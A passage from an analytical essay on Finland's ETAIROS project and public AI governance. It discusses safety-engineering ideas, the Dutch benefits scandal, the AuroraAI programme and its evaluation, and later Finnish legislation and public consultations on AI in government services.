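It does support one criticism of the guidelines, that they are vague about safety. The OECD's principles rule out "unreasonable" safety risks without explaining what makes a risk unreasonable, and the EU's expert group largely equated safety with reliable operation. But the Boeing software did what its designers had specified, given the reading it received. Dobbe draws on the work of the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, who traced nearly all serious accidents involving software over two decades to flawed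 requirements rather than coding errors.

In the Finnish article, Hallamaa and colleagues used the engineer Jens Rasmussen's distinction between *skill-based* action, which is routine, *rule-based* action, which applies a known procedure, and *knowledge-based* action, which people need when they don't understand a problem and no procedure fits it. They held that AI, at least in its current form, could not replace people in knowledge-based action. That is no longer true in general. Gao and colleagues describe coding agents that analyse requirements and write and test software, in some cases independently. An agent that tracks down an unfamiliar bug has to form a hypothesis, try a fix and revise the hypothesis if the fix fails, which is knowledge-based work by Rasmussen's definition. This doesn't show that an AI system could rescue a failing aircraft, where there may be no second attempt.

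Hallamaa and colleagues had another reason for keeping people in charge, which would still apply if AI improved. They thought that a decision in an unfamiliar situation reflects the values of the decision-maker's community, so choosing who decides means asking who ought to, as well as who is able to. Developers seem to hold a similar view, since most of the accountability rules that Gao and colleagues found require a human's approval.

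### When people disagree about the task

Safety methods work best when everyone agrees on what counts as an accident, as Boeing, the pilots and the passengers did when they all wanted the aircraft to land safely. When Hallamaa and Kalliokoski recommend resilience, meaning the ability to keep performing a task as conditions change, they assume that the task is ethically sound. In public policy, people often disagree about that. An office that looks for benefit fraud may see a missed fraudster as the main failure, while claimants have more to fear from a false accusation. If the office flags more people, it will catch more fraud but also accuse more innocent claimants. Safety research can help the office reduce both kinds of error, but it can't determine how many false accusations are acceptable for each fraud detected.

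The Dutch childcare benefits scandal shows how much depends on that decision. Officials wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of fraud, using a system that classified people by risk, and many families fell into debt and lost their homes. Dobbe analyses the scandal with a model from control engineering, in which whoever controls a process needs a goal that includes safety limits, a means of acting, a way to observe the results and an adequate picture of the process. The Dutch authorities used improper data, had no safeguards and did not consider what a false accusation does to a family. Dobbe argues that a safety analysis would have exposed the danger if it had included the human consequences. But a government determined to be hard on fraud could leave those out and still produce a technically faultless analysis. Dobbe recognises this difficulty, calls safety a deeply normative concept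 and wants vulnerable people to have a say in how authorities design and control such systems.

In 2020, a court in The Hague stopped another Dutch fraud detection system, SyRI, ruling that the legislation behind it violated the European Convention on Human Rights. The judges applied a general principle to a particular case, as the deductive model prescribes, and their ruling was decisive because the government had to obey it. This suggests that guidelines are weak mainly because nobody has to follow them, and only partly because of the deductive model.

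Ratti defends principles on different grounds. He thinks they work like a constitution, with people weighing them against one another and each community then working out more specific standards. In his view, critics who complain that a principle doesn't tell engineers what to build are treating it as a rule. He says they also confuse the kind of AI ethics that judges the aims and uses of AI with the kind that builds values into its design. This partly answers Hallamaa and Kalliokoski, but the EU's expert group included checklists for practitioners, so it is fair to ask whether practitioners can use them. Ratti's answer also requires a community able to turn principles into standards. Medicine has one, but Hallamaa and Kalliokoski's comparison suggests that AI design does not yet. Safety research could help build one, since safety specialists have already turned the general aim of preventing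 harm into tests, inspections and incident reports.

Hallamaa and Kalliokoski went further and hoped that AI ethics would become less philosophical. Hallamaa was more cautious in her article for KAN, where she discussed the safety scientist Erik Hollnagel's *efficiency-thoroughness trade-off*. Time spent preparing is time not spent on the task, so people become less efficient as they become more thorough, but they need both. She saw a similar conflict between making a product safe and making it easy to use, and advised giving safety more weight as the possible harm grows. She wrote that Hollnagel's principle could make conflicts between Europe's fundamental values visible, but she did not think it could resolve them.

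## What did ETAIROS advise public authorities to do, and what came of it?

In February 2021 six ETAIROS researchers advised Finnish decision-makers on how to organise the choices government has to make when aims such as safety and efficiency conflict in a public service. Emmi Koskimies, Mika Nieminen, Jari Stenvall, Hallamaa, Leikas and Henrikki Salo-Pöntinen gave this advice in a short policy brief, *Suomeen tarvitaan koordinoitu, vastuullisuutta korostava tekoälypolitiikka* ("Finland needs a coordinated AI policy that emphasises responsibility").

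### The 2021 policy brief

The researchers had interviewed decision-makers in the public and private sectors about what they expected from ethical AI and what they needed to achieve it. They quoted none of the interviewees and did not say how many there were, so a reader can't tell whether a finding reflects most of the interviews or only a few.

They found that Finland's means of regulating and steering AI were unfinished. Officials accepted new technology as part of their work but were wary of AI, partly because nobody had explained how to use it responsibly. Public bodies had started many pilot projects without tying them to national or regional programmes, and no organisation was clearly responsible for coordinating the whole. Funding was also short, with Finland spending about €215 million on AI development from all sources, while France planned to invest €1.5 billion by 2022.

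Koskimies and colleagues made five proposals:

- a national AI council, appointed by the government and perhaps attached to its Economic Council, to draft a responsible AI policy, recommend measures and monitor them
- a growth programme to combine existing funding, guidance and training
- "ecosystems", meaning networks in which companies and public bodies develop and introduce AI together
- assessment of AI's effects before and after deployment, with quality criteria as unambiguous as possible
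- better education in AI, from basic schooling to adult learning

The proposal on assessment comes closest to Hallamaa's other work for the project, in which she recommended impact management. The researchers wanted assessors to examine a technology before it was introduced, because its effects are hard to undo once it is in use. After its introduction, assessors should check whether it had brought the expected benefits and whether anyone had spotted and avoided the risks.

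The brief contains much less on accountability. Its title uses *vastuullisuus*, which means responsible conduct in general, as when a company calls itself responsible. The Finnish word for accountability, *vastuuvelvollisuus*, does not appear in the brief. Koskimies and colleagues discussed who should coordinate policy and who should assess its effects, but proposed nothing on explanation, appeal or redress for citizens. If a town's software wrongly put a family at the bottom of the list for a day-care place, a national council might learn from an assessment that such errors were common, but the family would need an official who could explain and correct the ranking. Finnish law already let people appeal against official decisions, which may be why the researchers left the subject out. They did observe that rules to protect users were falling behind the technology, and they wanted legislators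 to regulate the effects of AI instead of particular techniques.

The ETAIROS brief treats legitimacy mainly as a matter of cooperation. It argues that responsible AI requires commitment to values and goals that the parties have worked out together. But by parties it mostly means ministries, municipalities, companies and associations, and the interviews were with decision-makers, not with the people they make decisions about.

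They also presented responsibility as a competitive advantage, arguing that Finland could not outspend larger countries and should stand out by combining growth with ethics. Hallamaa was sceptical of the same pairing of aims in EU policy. The brief had six authors, so it is weak evidence of her own views on competitiveness, but her criticism applies to it. A thorough assessment may delay or stop a product, and the brief contains no rule for which aim should then give way. It also lists excessive caution among the obstacles to using AI, although according to safety research, caution often prevents accidents.

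### What Hallamaa's colleagues added

*How Should Public Administrations Foster the Ethical Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence?* (Sigfrids, Nieminen and colleagues, 2022) gives the project's fullest answer to how a state should steer AI. Four VTT researchers wrote it, without Hallamaa. It reviews academic proposals for public governance of AI. Three database searches between 2019 and 2021 found 2,240 separate papers, of which the researchers analysed 21.

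From these they built a model with four requirements. Governance should be *comprehensive*, covering everything from legislation to technical design, and *inclusive*, involving the people and organisations that AI affects. It should also be *institutionalised*, so that a permanent body is in charge, and *actionable*, so that principles come with practical tools and means of enforcement.

They argue for inclusion partly because, as the project's forums also assumed, outsiders know things designers do not. Such knowledge matters because regulators face the Collingridge dilemma: they must choose how to control a technology before wide use makes its effects clear. They also argue that inclusion adds legitimacy. Steering AI means trading some people's interests against those of others, and the people affected have more reason to accept the result if they had a say in it. Companies already have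 a say, because they influence which problems politicians notice. Delacroix and Wagner, two of the scholars in the review, argued that one should question the legitimacy of any ethical framework that the private sector has largely produced.

Sigfrids and colleagues did not want discussion to replace enforcement. Another of their sources, Clarke, considered self-regulation ineffective and proposed *co-regulation*, in which authorities negotiate legally binding rules with industry and other stakeholders. Several scholars wanted an agency with the power to approve or reject algorithms, like those that supervise medicines. These proposals fit the suspicion that ethics guidelines fail mainly because they are not binding.

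The review is a useful survey of proposals but weak evidence that any of them works. Sigfrids and colleagues acknowledged knowing of no systematic trials in real administrations. An earlier review by de Almeida and colleagues, which also covered 21 papers, proposed a much more top-down model, so the conclusion evidently depends a good deal on which papers reviewers select and what questions they try to answer. The VTT researchers also deliberately left out studies of how authorities use AI in their own decisions and services. Their model therefore covers how the state supervises other people's AI, and is less useful to a benefits office that wants to automate its own work.

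Sigfrids, Nieminen and colleagues (2023) then turned the model into proposals for Finland in the VTT report *Julkishallinto tukemassa eettisen tekoäly-yhteiskunnan rakentamista* ("Public administration in support of building an ethical AI society"). They repeated the call for a national body, citing the 2021 brief as its source, but gave the body a broader membership. It would run a forum where industry, civil society, state bodies and under-represented groups could debate AI policy. Researchers and authorities would also try out new digital ways for citizens to take part. Citizens and officials might not easily agree on these. At a workshop ETAIROS held in May 2023, participants discussed a survey in which citizens hoped for digital ways to influence decisions, while officials preferred to meet people face to face.

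The VTT report also goes further than the brief on accountability. Its writers wanted an established authority to supervise compliance with the law, and "clear chains of responsibility" for problems that AI causes. But they gave those chains only half a sentence in their list of measures. With such a chain, an injured citizen should at least know where to start. Sigfrids and colleagues acknowledged that their proposals did not rest on studies of what happens when governments carry them out.

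Finland had meanwhile been running an experiment of its own.

### AuroraAI

AuroraAI was a government programme that aimed to use AI to guide citizens to public services. Civil servants at the Ministry of Finance began developing the idea in 2017, and the programme ran from January 2020 to December 2022. Its planners wanted services to follow "life events" such as starting school, having a child or retiring, so that people would no longer be sent from one office to the next. In their most ambitious plans, each citizen could have a digital profile called DigiMe, and AI would compare it with the profiles of similar people to recommend services.

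*Governing Ethical AI Transformation* (Leikas, Johri and colleagues, 2022) describes how an ethics board tried to influence the programme. ETAIROS funded Leikas and one co-author, Nina Wessberg. The paper's criticisms carry more weight because two other co-authors worked for the Ministry of Finance and the state's digital agency, which were building the system.

The board had members from 15 organisations, including ministries, universities, voluntary associations and the Lutheran Church. It liked the goal of making services easier to find, but raised several practical objections:

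- DigiMe measured individual wellbeing with eight factors that the economist Joseph Stiglitz and colleagues had proposed for judging policies and the progress of whole societies.
- People might not be able to see which organisations held their data, or to block one of them.
- The programme had promised anonymity, but the system could only learn whether its advice helped if it followed the same users over time, which required accounts and profiles.
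- If the system recommended mental health services too readily, it could send teenagers with ordinary troubles into queues that were already weeks or months long.

The ministry did not set up the board until autumn 2020, three years after work on the idea had begun. By then the ministry had largely settled the concept and the technical plans, and Leikas and colleagues doubted that the board could still affect the programme's aims. They reported open suspicions of "ethics washing", the use of ethics talk to make a project look better than it is. The programme also had not involved ordinary citizens, although Finnish public projects are supposed to involve users at every stage. Its leaders argued that there was no point in asking the public yet about a grand vision that was decades away. Leikas and colleagues replied that the vision was the reason for the current work, and that a plan to transform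 society needs public acceptance before the state carries it out. This is the project's clearest statement on legitimacy, and it is convincing because public consultation can change little once the main choices have been made.

The programme often used the term "human-centric". *Human-centricity in AI governance* (Sigfrids, Leikas and colleagues, 2023) objected that policy documents tend to borrow the concept from product design, which treats people as users. Citizens can ask whether the state should offer a service at all, as well as whether it is convenient to use, and the paper argued that AI policy should make room for such questions.

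The ministry built a far more modest system than the one the ethicists had debated. According to FCAI's *What we learned from AuroraAI* (2023), by the technology researcher Santeri Räisänen, the AI existed in practice only as an addition to Zekki, an online wellbeing questionnaire for young people. Users answered ten questions and received recommendations that social workers had compiled. The board had worried that AuroraAI would recommend services too readily. In some larger municipalities, it added a recommendation for outreach youth work to every user's results, whatever they had answered.

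In October 2023, it was announced that AuroraAI would go offline at the end of the year. That November, FCAI's ethics board held a panel on AuroraAI's lessons. Niko Ruostetsaari of the Ministry of Finance described the programme as an experiment that had mainly clarified the law on government use of data, and dismissed the ethicists' worries as "dystopian fantasy" based on early plans. Wessberg concluded that responsible design is vital. The sociologist Aaro Tupasela asked whether many of the promised conveniences needed AI, since better-organised offices might provide them. In *Re-enchanted by AuroraAI*, Tupasela analysed the programme using the idea of "enchanted determinism", which means treating AI as both magical and reliably accurate.

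When an audience member asked what AuroraAI had cost and achieved, the ministry replied that it had cost €10 million and that the results were online. The ministry's final report, *Kansallisen tekoälyohjelma AuroraAI:n (AuroraAI-ohjelma) loppuraportti* (Ruostetsaari, 2023), recorded spending of €9.7 million against a budget of €11.2 million, with another €750,000 set aside for maintenance in 2023. About 85 per cent of the budget went on technology. The results included a recommendation engine, a shared interface between services, chatbot software, training materials and published source code that other organisations could reuse.

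The achievements are harder to judge. The consultancies Owal Group and 4Front evaluated the programme independently and, in Ruostetsaari's summary, found in February 2023 that it had delivered what the government required and broadly met its goals, although the goals were so general that it was difficult to tell. Eight months later the state announced the shutdown. An evaluation that counts finished components can evidently miss whether anyone benefits from them, which is a good argument for the 2021 brief's proposal to set clear criteria and check for actual benefits. The brief lists 4Front as a member of the ETAIROS consortium, so at least one partner was directly involved in evaluating the programme, but the evaluation was still not the kind the brief recommended.

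Räisänen also concluded that nobody could properly answer for AuroraAI without an agreed official account of what the state had built. The ministry defended what AuroraAI might have become and its critics attacked what the plans described, but the actual system matched neither.

### What the government did next

The brief's main proposal was a national council. The government has since been working on the same problem, mostly through ministers and officials. The OECD's *Progress in Implementing the European Union Coordinated Plan on Artificial Intelligence* describes a permanent coordination group for digitalisation that spans the branches of administration. In an overview from April 2025, the Finnish Government assigned the coordinating role on AI to a ministerial working group and its Digital Office (Valtioneuvosto, 2025). The Ministry of Finance was in charge of AI in public administration,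 the Ministry of Transport and Communications of data regulation, and the Ministry of Defence of military uses. This arrangement divides the work between ministries and does not provide the open forum that the VTT report called for.

The government was not satisfied with this arrangement either. At a round table on AI, the prime minister's side asked the Digital Office to find a better one. After interviewing representatives of six leading countries, the office proposed a new model of coordination in September 2025 (Digitoimisto 2025). A related project was to define Finland's strengths in AI, and ways of sharing good practice, by October 2026. The 2021 brief had also compared Finland with other countries and found its coordination inadequate. This shows that the researchers had identified a lasting problem, but not that the government learned of it from them, since anyone who compared Finland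 with Britain or France might have reached the same view.

The state's guidance for developers of digital services contains one visible trace of ETAIROS. Suomi.fi's reading list, *Materials in order of publication, from newest to oldest*, includes a post from the project's blog in which Marika Lanne of VTT argued for giving stakeholders a voice in discussions of responsible AI. The list also includes an *MIT Technology Review* article on small AI models. Whoever compiled it knew of the project and thought the post worth reading, but this doesn't show that official guidance was based on the project's research.

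Finnish law has moved further on automated decisions. Section 53e of the Administrative Procedure Act, in force since 1 May 2023, bars authorities from automating decisions that require case-by-case discretion, as Sigfrids and colleagues explain. An office may therefore let software grant a benefit that depends only on age and income, but a person must judge whether a parent's circumstances are exceptional. This is in line with Hallamaa's view that moral responsibility stays with people.

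The EU's AI Act adds different obligations for the provider of an AI system and for its user. Kuntaliitto, the association of Finnish municipalities, has complained that the terms "provider", "user", "AI system" and "profiling" are open to interpretation. If a town develops a system with a company, it may be unclear when the town takes on a provider's duties. The association wants clearer guidance and advice aimed at the public sector. Chains of responsibility need more than half a sentence of explanation, because the town and the company could each believe that the other must answer for a fault.

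Advice raises a different problem, because an office can harm someone without making any decision. If a chatbot wrongly tells a carer that she does not qualify for an allowance, she may never apply. She then has no refusal to appeal, and the office may never learn of the mistake. AuroraAI was meant to recommend services, and the government now wants to use AI more widely for advice. *Consultation Response* (O'Rourke, 2026) records that in March 2026 the government was consulting on an amendment to the Act on the Provision of Digital Services that would cover AI in advisory services.

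Researchers from Trust-M, a project on digital public services for migrants, responded to the proposal. Trust-M's *Our Comments on Finland’s Plans to Expand the Use of AI* lists human oversight, consultation of stakeholders, digital sovereignty and expertise within the public sector as their main themes. In the full comments, the researchers argued that authorities must be technically able to steer and supervise the systems in their services (Trust-M, 2026). They also wanted coordination, which had been recommended in the ETAIROS brief five years earlier. They proposed that the law require a national network to share and coordinate municipalities' work on AI, which would particularly help small towns.

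Public participation has made more progress. In autumn 2025 the Finnish future fund Sitra and the technology company Reaktor held an online discussion about AI with nearly 6,500 participants. Reaktor's *Finns want AI in public services to be transparent, European, and human-led* (2026) reports broad agreement among them, and the organisers used the results to write a rulebook for language models in public services. Leikas and colleagues describe an earlier Finnish study with similar results. Its 21 participants wanted to know why a service existed and what happened to their data, and they wanted to be able to talk to a person.

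People who join an online discussion are not a random sample of Finns, and Reaktor was describing its own project. But the organisers asked thousands of people before writing the rules, whereas AuroraAI's planners had put off asking the public. Sitra and Reaktor cannot make an authority follow the rulebook, so its effect will depend on whether officials adopt it or legislators write parts of it into law.
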